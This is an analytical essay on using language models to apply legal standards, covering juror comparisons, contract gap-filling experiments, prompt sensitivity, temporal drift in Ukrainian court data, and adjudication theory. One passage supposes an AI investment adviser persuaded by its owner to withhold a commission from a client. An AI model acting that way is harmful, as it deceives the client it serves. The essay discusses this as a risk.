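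About half the participants gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only the reasonable amount. Each model answered every question 20 times, for 13,000 answers in all. The researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's. They did not score either group for correctness, because most of the questions have no single correct number.

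The models' answers broadly tracked people's and mostly stayed within the human range, though the two sets were statistically distinguishable. The models' answers varied less, and the models sometimes gave a fixed answer where people's answers differed widely, treating a standard as a rule. They also tended to give answers more favorable to governments and corporations, and their answers were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these last findings as suggestive and call for more systematic research.

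The lack of variety in a model's answers matters even if its typical answer is right. Suppose half of all jurors think a shop should clean up a spill within 10 minutes and half would allow 30. A shop that takes 20 minutes has an even chance of losing in front of a single juror. If the shop's lawyer relied on a model that always answers "15 minutes", she would conclude that the shop had broken the law. The full range of jurors' answers would show her that half of them disagree.

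Both the models and the human participants gave quick impressions. The models were told to answer with a number and no reasoning. The participants spent an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds on the survey, or about 16 seconds a question. Jurors, by contrast, hear evidence and argument about one spill and then discuss it.

Ordinary opinion is also the wrong comparison for some of the questions. Patel and colleagues asked how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant. In 2012 the US Supreme Court held that attaching a tracker to a car is a search, and searches usually require a warrant. A model that answered "zero" would differ from many lay people but describe the law more accurately. Some of the models' apparent rigidity could reflect legal limits that the participants did not know.

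Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, looked for similarities in how people and models reach such judgments, as well as in their answers. In his negligence experiments, models, like people, gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, although textbooks often present negligence as a comparison of costs and benefits. This suggests that a model can learn what sways ordinary people even where that differs from the official account of the law. It also complicates Posner's explanation, since the pretraining text includes far more than judicial opinions.

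### Guessing a hidden contract term

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein raise an objection that applies to all these comparisons. They call interpretation by language models "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive facade with nothing behind it. They argue that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretations are correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". On this view, a model's agreement with judges or jurors doesn't show that its interpretations are correct.

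In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) designed an experiment to meet this objection. They took real contracts, hid a clause from each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then used the rest of the contract to predict which of four possible answers the hidden clause gave. The researchers knew the right answer because the signed contract contained it.

In one contract, a talent agency had booked a rapper for a concert. The researchers imagined that he fell shortly beforehand and had to cancel, and the question was whether the agency was still entitled to its commission. Under the hidden clause it was, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Another contract concerned a bottle manufacturer that had made 110,000 extra bottles after its customer, a tea company, forecast that it would need them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer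 charge for goods made in response to a forecast as well as those formally ordered. The third was an injured worker's fee agreement with his lawyers, whom he had bypassed by settling directly with his employer.

Arbel and Hoffman tested 465 lay people, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. They also ran six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 20 times each. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Lay people were correct 55 percent of the time, law students did slightly better, and the lawyers and judges reached 59 percent. The models averaged 88 percent, ranging from 70 percent for the weakest to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

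The lawyers' lead over the other human readers was not statistically significant, and on the bottle contract they did worse than the lay readers. Most of the lawyers who went wrong assumed that the customer had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible commercial arrangement but not the one these parties had agreed on. The models had no advantage over lay readers on this contract either. All 84 model runs that had answered the main question correctly got a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge wrong, and 81 of them chose the contract price printed prominently near the beginning.

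A model could do well at this task by knowing what such contracts usually say, without learning much from the contract itself. The researchers therefore changed what the models could read. They also tested the models on 119 recent commercial contracts, most from 2026, with one clause hidden in each.

| Test of the models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, as written | 88% |
| Same contracts, rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
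| Same contracts, title only | 68% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Of these, hidden clause was the usual one | 94% |
| Of these, hidden clause departed from the usual one | 60% |

The models scored 63 points above chance with the full contracts and 43 points above chance with only the titles. So about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations and one-third from the text, which matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. The split varied greatly between contracts. Removing the text did not change the models' answers about the lawyers' fee, but it reduced their accuracy on the rapper's contract almost to chance.

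Memorization is unlikely to explain the result. Of the 119 recent contracts, 112 became public after training ended for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both models did as well on those 112 as on the whole set. The multiple-choice format is a more serious concern, because a question can reveal its own answer. In another test, with 145 contracts and yes-or-no questions, the models often picked the winner from the description of the dispute alone. On the disputes the models found hard, adding the contract text raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent, a large improvement but still no better than chance.

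The 60 percent figure for unusual clauses is the most relevant to legal disputes, and the least certain. The averages imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses departed from the usual terms, so the figure could easily be off by 15 points. The researchers also used a model to decide which clauses were unusual. Nobody has tested people on those 119 contracts, and the lawyers' 59 percent comes from the three original ones, so the researchers' claim that the models still beat every group of people on unusual terms does not rest on a direct comparison. Lawyers might well do worse on such terms, as they did on the bottles.

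All six models also gave the wrong answer on the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If each model were independently wrong 13 percent of the time, the chance that all six would be wrong on even one of the 119 contracts would be less than one in a thousand. In all five cases, the hidden clause reversed a conventional term. Asking several models is therefore a poor way to check for this type of error, because they share the bias toward conventional terms that causes it.

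### From contracts to public standards

Arbel and Hoffman have answered the objection for one class of legal questions. Contract law is mostly meant to give the parties the deal they made, and what they agreed is a fact about the past. An experimenter can hide the written record of the agreement and see who can work out what it was. The same method would work for wills, where the goal is to carry out a dead person's wishes. Arbel and Hoffman suggest it might extend to treaties, patents and perhaps statutes.

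The method of hiding a clause and having a model recover it transfers badly to a standard such as reasonable care. The agency and the rapper had already settled who would bear the loss before the researchers hid the commission clause. A legislature that tells drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance has not set a specific distance for trucks with linked brakes, so there is no existing answer for a model to recover.

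Some contracts have the same problem, as Arbel and Hoffman accept. Parties who cannot agree on a point sometimes leave it vague on purpose and hope that it never comes up, so there is no shared intention for a court to find. Public standards often resemble these contracts more than the ones in the experiment, because a legislature may choose the word "reasonable" when its members cannot agree on anything more exact. American contract law treats such contracts differently. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law, courts that supply a missing term should first consider what the parties would probably have agreed to. They should turn to community standards of fairness only if there was in fact no agreement.

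Researchers can also test models by hiding official decisions instead of contract terms. CaseHOLD, a 2021 dataset, removes the holding of a cited case, and a model must pick it from a list. Each question has a definite answer, but that answer is only what the court held. A model that used the rest of the *Goodman* opinion to identify Holmes's rule that a driver must get out of the vehicle would have earned full marks, although the Court later backed away from that rule in *Pokora*. Grimmelmann and his co-authors are therefore right that, for public standards, agreement with an official does not prove correctness.

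The argument that nobody can measure whether a model has found the true meaning of "reasonable" applies equally to judges. It therefore gives no reason to think judges are more accurate than models. A case for preferring judges has to rest on something else, such as their right to make the choice.

In the contract experiments, the models leaned toward the usual term even when the parties had chosen another. A model that applied public standards with the same tendency would have been inclined to side with the tug owners in *The T. J. Hooper*, because most tugs had no radios. It would go wrong when a court uses a standard to require more than an industry's usual practice.

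### Rewording the question

A legal standard should not give a different answer because someone phrased the question differently. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, law professor Jonathan Choi reports that models' judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". Output processing turns what the model produces into a definite answer, for example by reading its first word or by comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

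Arbel and Hoffman found more stability. Differently trained models, with the answers in random order, mostly agreed about the hidden clauses. But their yes-or-no test showed some instability. They asked each question twice, once about whether one party should win and once about whether the other should, and in about 15 percent of disputes the winner depended on which party the question named.

When rewording a question reverses a model's answer, how serious that is depends on how close the dispute was. If the model's estimate moves from 52 percent to 48, its answer changes from "yes" to "no" even though the estimate has barely moved. A drop from 90 percent to 10 would mean that the model had no stable estimate at all. Counting reversed answers does not distinguish the two, so tests of stability should report probabilities as well. Human judges are also inconsistent. The 61 judges in the choice-of-law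 experiment split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

Still, a litigant can exploit a model's instability in a way he cannot exploit a judge's, because he gets only one hearing before the judge but can put his question to a model in many forms and show the court only the answer he likes. Suppose each rewording has a 15 percent chance of reversing an unfavorable answer, independently of the others. Ten rewordings would give him about an 80 percent chance of at least one favorable answer. Real rewordings are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but the court would still need to see all ten answers to know how much weight to give the favorable one. Contracting parties could limit the problem by naming a model and a procedure in advance.

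The answer can also change with the model. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that a firm or court selecting an AI tool is choosing among competing philosophies of contract. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that one ought to keep or, as Holmes thought, an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner recommends checking important advice on several systems. This would reveal such disagreements, but the shared errors in the contract experiments show that models can also agree on a wrong answer.

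Arguments can also change a model's answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model acting as judge received the facts of a case, a summary of the legal issue, and arguments for each side written by another model. The researchers found that the quality of the arguments could significantly influence the decision. Scottish Legal News reported in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* that every major model they tested could be persuaded.

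Judges should be somewhat open to persuasion. Cardozo decided *Pokora* partly on what each side had shown, and hearings would serve no purpose if arguments could not change a court's decision. The worry is that a model may respond to skillful writing when the facts and the law have not changed. Human judges may do so too, so a fair comparison would give judges and models the same pairs of strong and weak arguments.

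Persuadability is harder to defend in a learned standard that guides an AI's conduct, because no opposing lawyer is present when the AI decides. This is true of a self-driving car choosing its speed in fog, and of an AI investment adviser deciding whether to tell a client about a commission. If the adviser's owner writes a persuasive enough argument that a particular commission needs no disclosure, the client will not be there to answer it.

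## Keeping a learned standard up to date when the law changes

The experiments with judges, jurors and contracts tested models on law that did not change. A learned standard in daily use would have to keep up with law that does, sometimes suddenly. In *Analogies and Disanalogies Between Machine-Driven and Human-Driven Legal Judgement*, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, concludes that the similarities between legal judgment by people and by machines are weaker than the differences. One difference is how they handle change. Markou quotes Binns's point that a new precedent can contradict an old one and take its place, whereas new training data only add to what a model has learned and do not overrule it as a whole.

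### One decision against two hundred

Suppose a state's courts have long held businesses liable when a customer slips on a spill, even if the staff had no chance to find it. A database contains 200 such decisions, all with the same recorded facts and all in the customer's favor. Then a shopper slips on the spill from a jar that broke seconds earlier, and the state's highest court overrules the old cases, holding that a business is liable only if its staff had a reasonable time to discover the spill. From that day, trial judges must rule for a business whose staff did not have that time.

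A model trained with the usual loss gives cases with identical recorded facts a probability equal to the share that came out one way. Once the new decision joins the database, the probability of liability is:

> 200 / 201 = 99.5 percent

The right answer is close to zero, but the estimate falls to 50 percent only when the database contains 200 contrary decisions. That takes twenty years if courts decide ten such cases a year. It would probably take longer, because people seldom litigate a point that the highest court has just settled, and the clearer the overruling is, the less they will litigate it.

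The model also can't tell an overruling from a mistake using the table alone. If a trial judge had misread the old law and let one shop off, the database would again show 200 decisions one way and one the other, and 99.5 percent would have been about right. To distinguish them, the model would need to know which court made the decision and what that court said about the earlier cases.

A model can also follow contrary decisions when it should ignore them. Markou draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. People revise a cognitive expectation when events contradict it, as a forecaster does when it rains on a day she expected to be dry. They keep a normative expectation even when someone violates it, so a theft doesn't persuade anyone that stealing is now allowed. A model trained only on outcomes revises its predictions in both cases.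 If trial judges disliked the new ruling and kept finding shops liable in another 300 cases, the model would predict liability more confidently, although an appeal court ought to reverse all 300.

### Ways to update the model

The simplest remedy is to retrain on recent cases and drop the rest. With ten decisions a year and a five-year cutoff, the training set still contains 50 old decisions on the day of the overruling, and the estimate takes two and a half years to reach 50 percent. A one-year cutoff shortens that to six months but leaves only ten cases to learn from.

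A developer can instead keep every case and give older ones less weight. Suppose a decision's weight halves every five years, and the 200 old decisions are spread evenly over twenty years. Together they carry as much weight as about 67 new decisions, so the estimate just after the overruling is 98.5 percent. Halving the weight every year would lower it to about 93 percent. In this example, the estimate falls to 50 percent after roughly one half-life.

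Both methods treat age as a sign that a decision is no longer law, but old decisions often remain law. Courts still cite tort and contract precedents that are decades old, yet with a five-year half-life, a 36-year-old decision has less than one percent of the weight of a new one.

In relabeling, the developer changes the recorded outcome of each old case to what it would be under the new rule. If she reverses all 200, the estimate drops to zero at once. However, a new rule often depends on facts that the old courts had no reason to establish. Many of the 200 judgments will not mention how long the spill had been on the floor, because it made no difference under the old rule. Illinois's 1981 change to its rule on careless victims created the same difficulty. Records of earlier cases would show such victims receiving nothing. To relabel those cases with reduced damages, the developer would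 need each victim's percentage of fault, which the old juries did not have to determine.

A language model that looks up the law when someone asks a question can follow an overruling without retraining. If the search returns the new decision and leaves out the 200 old ones, the model reads the current rule and can apply it to every similar case. Retrieval is the best answer to Binns, whose contrast concerns training. But it requires an up-to-date list of which decisions are still good law. Lawyers have long used such lists, called citators, in which editors record how later decisions treated earlier ones. Someone therefore still has to do the relabeling, though one citator can serve many models.

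Search programs can also go out of date. Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024) collected 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for *ECtHR-PCR*. They trained search models on judgments up to 2014 and tested them on those from 2018 to 2022. Each program was given only the facts of a case and had to find the earlier judgments that the court cited. The performance of models that had learned to match texts by meaning declined more over the test years than that of a standard keyword search. They attribute this to the growing number of citations to judgments that the models had not seen in training.

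They also found that more than half the judgments from the latest five years had not yet been cited, and suggested that future systems use citation counts as a sign of relevance. A search program that did this without adjusting for each judgment's age would rank a new overruling decision low when people most needed to find it.

Users can catch some of these failures if the system shows them the cases behind its answer. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* argues that anything useful a prediction program tells a judge about an individual case comes from its explanations, not its predictions. A judge needs to see the decisions behind a figure like "99.5 percent" to check whether they have been overruled.

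Updating a model may also leave users unable to understand how or why its behavior has changed. Hatherley (2025) calls this problem update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A court that overrules a precedent normally explains what it is changing. A model retrained on the new spill case might also start giving different answers about icy parking lots, without anyone announcing the change. A developer can put the same test questions to the old and new versions and publish the differences. That would show users which answers changed, but not why.

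### Who decides what a court overruled

Relabeling and citators both need someone to say which earlier decisions have lost their force. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* contains an exact definition. It treats a later decision as overruling an earlier one if five conditions hold:

- The earlier decision was relevant to the later case.
- The earlier decision came first.
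- The two courts ruled for opposite sides.
- The later court had the power to overrule the earlier one.
- The later decision was not itself per incuriam.

The power to overrule depends on how the legal system ranks its courts. Write H(*a*, *b*) if court *a* is higher than court *b*, and B(*a*, *a*) if court *a* is bound by its own past decisions. Court *a* then has the power to overrule court *b*, written O(*a*, *b*), on these terms:

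> O(*a*, *b*) if and only if H(*a*, *b*), or *a* = *b* and not B(*a*, *a*)

In the model's version of the English courts, the UK Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions because they don't bind it, but the Court of Appeal must follow its own.

The conditions can interact. Suppose decision 2 departs from decision 1 but is later found to have ignored a binding precedent. Decision 2 then loses its power to overrule, and decision 1 is good law again. But if a higher court had already overruled that precedent, decision 2 was valid after all. A program has to trace the whole chain to determine whether a case is still good law.

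In the paper's main example, a High Court judge faces six relevant earlier decisions, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. A simple count favors the plaintiff. But one decision on each side comes from a county court, which cannot bind the High Court. Of the plaintiff's other three, the Supreme Court has overruled one, and another was decided per incuriam. That leaves one decision for each side. The defendant's comes from the higher court, so the judge must rule for the defendant.

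A program could look up dates, courts and outcomes, which are all matters of record, but not relevance, which is deliberately left undefined in the logic to allow for different theories of precedent. Deciding what is relevant is nearly all of the difficulty in the spill example. Suppose 120 of the 200 old cases involved shops, 50 involved restaurants and 30 involved hotels, and the highest court's opinion mentions only shops. If the restaurant cases were relevant to its decision, they are overruled, and the estimated chance that a restaurant is liable falls almost to zero once the database is relabeled. If they were not relevant, they stand, and the estimate is close to 100%. More data on old spills would not help the developer decide whether the restaurant cases were relevant.

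Lawyers have competing theories about how far a decision applies. Santosh and colleagues contrast Lord Halsbury's view, that a court's reasoning binds later courts, with Arthur Goodhart's, which relies on an analogy between the facts of the two cases. If the court had reasoned that nobody should pay for a danger they could not have discovered, the ruling would extend to restaurants under Halsbury's view. Under Goodhart's, someone would have to decide whether a restaurant is enough like a shop.

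Santosh and colleagues found that programs located the cited judgments more easily from their legal reasoning than from their facts. They take this as evidence for Halsbury's view, but the evidence is indirect because the reasoning sections also discuss the most important facts.

Courts also rarely overrule a decision outright. *What About the Precedent* (2021) suggests that judges who disagree with a precedent find it easier to say that the facts differ than to challenge its logic. The law then changes as it did in *Pokora*, where the Court narrowed the old decision but left it standing. A citator can show that a later court has limited a case, but a developer can't tell from that warning which labels to change.

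A developer who reverses the labels of the 50 restaurant cases has in effect ruled on restaurants. She may well be right. Any lawyer advising a restaurant would also have to form a view, but the developer's would apply to every restaurant whose dispute the model handles. She could instead remove the 50 cases from the training data and have the system report that the question is unsettled. That would leave it to a court to decide, if a restaurant case ever reached one.

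### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

Some of the most detailed measurements of temporal drift, the loss of accuracy when a model trained on older cases meets newer ones, come from Ukraine. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Volodymyr Ovcharov divided Ukrainian court decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea onward (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). He trained a separate simple word-frequency classifier on 5,000 decisions from each period, then tested each classifier on 1,000 decisions from every period.

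| Trained on | Accuracy on 2008–2013 | Accuracy on 2014–2021 | Accuracy on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 86.5% | 76.3% | 58.6% |
| 2014–2021 | 83.2% | 83.7% | 64.5% |
| 2022–2026 | 79.5% | 80.4% | 69.3% |

The pre-war classifier scored 27.9 points lower on wartime cases than on pre-war cases. The wartime classifier scored only 7.0 points below the pre-war classifier on pre-war cases.

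But the two figures measure different things. The 27.9 points compare one classifier on two sets of cases, and the wartime cases were harder, since even the classifier trained on them reached only 69.3 percent. On the same wartime cases, the pre-war classifier scored 10.7 points lower than the wartime one. That gap is a fairer measure of the effect of outdated training, and it isn't far from 7.0. The remaining 17.2 points reflect the difficulty of the wartime cases.

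A larger study gives stronger evidence that performance falls mostly when models trained on older cases are applied to newer ones, rather than the reverse. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 428,000 civil and commercial decisions and four versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that is small by current standards. Each model read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Models trained on pre-war cases lost between 11.2 and 27.2 points in average F1 score on wartime cases, and scored 13 to 18 points below models trained on wartime cases. On pre-war cases, three of the four wartime models scored slightly higher than their pre-war counterparts, and the fourth scored 3.6 points lower.

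Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language accumulates. Wartime judgments still apply pre-war statutes, so a model trained on them learns both old and new law, whereas a pre-war model had no martial law in its training data. He also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these cannot explain much in the larger study, which left out criminal cases. Accuracy could also have fallen because the people going to court and the kinds of dispute they brought had changed, even if every legal standard kept its meaning. Accumulation also describes overruling poorly, because a court that overrules a precedent removes something from the law. The studies show that models become less accurate on later cases, but they don't isolate the problem in Binns's contrast.

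Retraining in chronological order repaired most of the damage. Ovcharov took pre-war models and continued their training on each later period. The two general-purpose models gained 16.5 and 19.0 points on wartime cases and lost nothing on pre-war ones. When he trained them in reverse order, they lost 12 to 14 points on wartime cases, because the older cases overwrote what they had learned from the newer ones. He ran each version only once or twice, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The wartime stage used 120,000 decisions that Ukrainian courts had already made.

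Much larger models also did worse on the wartime cases. In a sample of 504 decisions, Nemotron Super 3's accuracy fell from 90.5 percent on pre-war cases to 61.3 percent on wartime ones, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 88.1 to 66.1 percent. Ovcharov had not trained either model on these decisions, so the drop may be due more to the difficulty of the cases than to outdated learning.

### Recognizing an overruled case

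Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether five language models could identify overruled cases. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the majority in the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of each overruling opinion (median length about 17,600 words) and had to name every case it overruled.

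Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73.3 percent of the time, GPT-5 71.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.5 percent. The other two models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, possibly because of the length of the text or the format of the answer. Models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, or picked a case that the opinion merely cited. GPT-5 was right for 82 percent of overrulings since 1954 but only 35 percent of those before 1882, though the earlier group had only 17 pairs.

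Zhang and colleagues then gave the models both case names and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Both models rejected every suggestion that the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone rule that out.

The models date from mid-2025, and their successors probably read long opinions better. A good citator would identify express overrulings like these anyway. But newer models would not remove the limits of the test itself. Zhang and colleagues left out precedents that a later court had only limited or distinguished, so *Goodman* would not have qualified. They also did not ask how far each overruling reached. A harder test would give a model the overruling opinion and a list of older cases, ask which ones survive, and compare the answers with what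 courts later held.

### Correcting errors and extending categories

Retraining and retrieval bring a model up to date after a court has changed the law. Whether machine learning could also do what the court does when it changes the law is a separate question. Markou argues that machine learning can model the correction of past errors but not the extension of old categories to new facts. This argument goes back to Deakin and Markou, who compared the correction of errors to backpropagation, the procedure used in most neural networks to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

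Deakin and Markou attribute the extension of categories to natural language, which makes it possible to extrapolate from existing precedents to new situations. In 2022 they thought machine learning was unlikely to capture this extrapolation well. Markou calls it "forward-propagation", an awkward name because every neural network does forward propagation, which just means calculating an output from an input.

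Current language models considerably weaken this claim because they can argue for extending a category, as with the ride-hailing driver's years of service. Suppose a cleaning robot leaks oil in a supermarket aisle, and its sensors register the leak but no person sees it. A language model can argue that the robot's sensors count as the staff's eyes, so the shop had time to discover the spill. It can also argue that the robot is mere equipment, like a leaking freezer. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) held that the models of its day came "nowhere close" to what a judge needs to shape the law. That conclusion needs testing before it is applied to today's models. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a landmark decision, give it the facts of the case, and have lawyers compare its reasoning with the court's.

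Markou still maintained in 2026 that the gap is "not a technical lag but a difference of operation". This is hard to defend as a claim about what models can write, but more convincing as a claim about what makes an extension of the law correct. Markou says the legal system generates its own ground truth. If the state's highest court holds that a robot's sensors count as the staff's eyes, later evidence cannot show that the court guessed wrong, because its ruling is now part of what lawyers check other answers against.

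A model's argument, even if equally good, remains a proposal until someone with authority adopts it. In Deakin and Markou's evolutionary terms, language models can provide plenty of variation, but selection and retention still depend on the courts. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* likewise predicted that ethical problems would remain even if models matched human ability.

Extrapolation can also hide gaps in the law. A model built on a table of facts has no entry for a robot, so a user can see that something is missing. A language model will give a fluent answer whether or not the law covers robots, so its users may not notice the gap.

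### When the model settles the disputes

Every remedy so far depends on courts continuing to decide cases. Suppose 100 spill disputes arise each year. Courts decide ten and the parties settle the rest. If both sides come to trust a model's forecast, courts might decide only two a year. Collecting 200 contrary decisions would then take a hundred years instead of twenty.

The result is worse if the developer records the model's own answers as outcomes. At 99.5 percent, the model resolves the other 98 disputes in the customer's favor. The courts follow the new law and rule for the business in both of their cases. If all 100 results go into the training data each year, the estimated probability of liability after *t* years is:

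> (200 + 98*t*) / (201 + 100*t*)

The figure is 98.3 percent after ten years and never falls below 98 percent, even though every court that considers the question rejects the model's answer.

A developer can avoid this by recording where each outcome came from and training only on court decisions. The model's indirect influence is harder to remove. Lawyers who consult it will drop arguments it rates as hopeless, and some judges may follow its forecast. The resulting decisions then enter the database as if they were independent of the model.

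A shared forecast also removes the disagreement about the likely outcome that, in Priest and Klein's account, leads to trials. Even if the model gives each side a 50 percent chance of winning, parties who accept that estimate save money by settling for half the claim. Such settlements keep close cases out of court, although courts and models could learn most from them. The people who still litigated would include large organizations that wanted a particular precedent, so fewer and less typical parties would shape the law.

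Cheap forecasts could also lead people to bring new cases. A customer who now drops a good claim because she can't afford advice might pursue it if she knew her chances. But if the business has the same forecast, it will usually pay her before trial, which helps her without adding to the law.

Mireille Hildebrandt titled a 2020 chapter "Code Driven Law: Scaling the Past and Freezing the Future" (cited in Sileno's 2022 paper *Code-driven Law NO, Normware SI!*). Her title refers to law written as computer code, which Sileno lists separately from data-driven law, but it also fits a learned standard, because the model applies past decisions to everyone at once and so leaves fewer occasions to change them. In Markou's account, Hildebrandt thinks legal certainty depends on "the need to interpret, the ability to contest", so a system that ended argument about the law would not make it more certain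 in her sense. In "Cyborg Justice" (2019), Rebecca Crootof warned of "technological-legal lock-in" even where human judges work with AI instead of being replaced by it.

Private arbitration is a partial analogy. Arbitrators decide many disputes that would otherwise go to court, but their awards are often confidential and do not bind later courts. Landes and Posner argued in 1979 that parties who hire a private judge have little reason to pay for a precedent that mostly helps other people. Myriam Gilles argued in *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016) that arbitration clauses threatened the development of whole areas of law, including consumer and employment law. That year, Lord Thomas, then head of the judiciary in England and Wales, complained that arbitration was holding back the development of English commercial law.

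These claims rest more on argument than on measurement, since nobody can count the precedents courts would have made. The comparison with arbitration is also inexact. An arbitrator hears both sides and can respond to a new kind of dispute, even if nobody else learns of the decision, whereas a forecast based on overruled cases repeats the old answer. But a model's operator could publish its results, and a party who disliked a forecast could still sue unless a contract prevented it.

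### What lawmakers would have to go on

A defender of learned standards can reply that legislatures and agencies also keep the law up to date. They can amend a standard without waiting for someone to be hurt and sue, and they can state how far the change reaches. A statute could apply the new spill rule to shops, restaurants and hotels from the first of July, so the developer would not have to guess whether it covers restaurants. Texas and Georgia did something similar when they changed their following-distance laws for linked trucks. A legislature could also order the operator of a model to apply an amendment overnight, much faster than a ruling spreads through the lower courts.

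However, lawmakers first have to find out where a standard is failing, and decided cases are one way they do. Montana adopted a daytime speed limit within months of a court decision striking down part of its old law. When the Illinois legislature barred claims by people who are more than half at fault, it could draw on five years of cases under the courts' new rule. A decided case gives lawmakers evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge, and often a judge's account of why the existing wording did not work. It can also draw attention to someone with no political influence, such as an injured customer who can make a court answer her claim but would struggle to get a bill introduced.

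The model's own records could replace some of this information and in some ways improve on it. An operator that handled every spill dispute in the state would know about small claims that never reach a court today, and might discover that one kind of floor causes most of the falls. The records would be less useful for discovering that the standard itself was wrong. If a shop owner thought it unjust to pay for a jar that had broken seconds earlier, but paid because the forecast was 99.5 percent, the records would show only that the claim was settled.

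Even a well-informed legislature would usually have to write its amendment in general terms, such as "a reasonable time to discover the spill". Someone would then have to decide whether ten minutes is reasonable in a crowded supermarket. On the day the statute took effect, there would be no decisions under it for a model to learn from.

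## Reasons, hearings and the authority to decide

Better engineering and timely legislation might one day fix all these faults, so that a learned standard always gave the answer a good court would give. Suppose a customer then slips on spilled soup in a restaurant, in the state whose highest court has so far changed the law only for shops. The model's output is that the restaurant owes her nothing, and a good court would have held the same. Several objections to letting that output settle her claim would remain, because they don't depend on the model being wrong.

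### A hearing before a machine

Lon Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions in how the people affected take part. Litigants present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor, rather than voting as they would in an election. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he wrote that whatever destroys the meaning of that participation "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself". Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), draw the implication that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines cannot respond to reasons.

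The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a moral reason for hearings. In a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, he writes that law treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a norm applies to them. The restaurant's customer may want to say that a waiter stepped over the soup twice before she fell. Deciding her case by calculation, without hearing from her, would deny her that respect.

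Her story also shows why even a perfect model would need a hearing. A good court's answer depends on what the parties prove, as *Pokora* depended on what the railway had failed to show about the boxcars. The model can match that answer only if someone collects the evidence first, and Fuller's definition doesn't prevent a machine from doing this. It could take the customer's testimony, question the waiter and invite each side to answer the other. Fuller considered a hearing a sham if the decision rested on grounds wholly outside the parties' arguments. An investigator can check for that more easily with a model than with a judge, because the investigator can remove an argument and run the case again.

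A machine may be unable to recognize people as members of the community. Psychologists have found that people value a chance to speak, even when it has little influence on the result, because it gives them this recognition, but they have to believe that someone listened. Fuller's argument rules out imposing a forecast on a person who has had no chance to answer it. A machine that takes evidence and argument from both sides could satisfy it, unless being heard requires a listener who understands.

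In *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* (2011), Waldron also argued that standards make people think about their own conduct, even if they never go to court. With a fixed limit, a driver need only watch her speedometer, but to drive at a reasonable speed she has to pay attention to the road. If a model calculates the reasonable speed and displays it on her dashboard, she again need only watch a number, even if the number is always right.

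The philosopher Seana Shiffrin similarly defends some "fog" in the law. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) recounts her evidence from "shared space" streets, where planners remove markings and signals so that drivers and pedestrians have to work out who goes first. This seems to make drivers more attentive and can reduce speeds and accidents. But it is hard on anyone who can't make eye contact with a driver. In 2018 the British government asked councils to pause some of these schemes after complaints on behalf of blind and disabled people.

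The value of thinking for oneself also varies with the question. A tenant who wants her deposit back gains nothing from working out for herself what the law requires of her landlord. A company director deciding whether a deal is fair to small shareholders should probably think it through himself, and a model that supplies the answer may leave him worse at recognizing unfairness when no model is available. This concern doesn't apply to self-driving cars, since there is no driver whose habits could suffer.

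### Reasons that commit

A court that rejects the customer's claim normally explains why. Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that anyone who gives a reason commits herself to something broader than the decision. If the court writes that the customer loses because the soup had been on the floor for only five minutes, it has also told everyone that it would reject a claim over a four-minute spill, and the next restaurant can hold the court to that.

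A language model can write the same sentence, but writing it does not change the model's weights, so nothing requires its next answer to be consistent with this one. The next day, a customer who slipped on a spill that had been on the floor for four minutes might win, and the model's explanation would be just as fluent. Although a model that was always right would never contradict itself, the people living under its rulings could not know that it was always right. Consistency with published reasons is one of the few things they could check for themselves.

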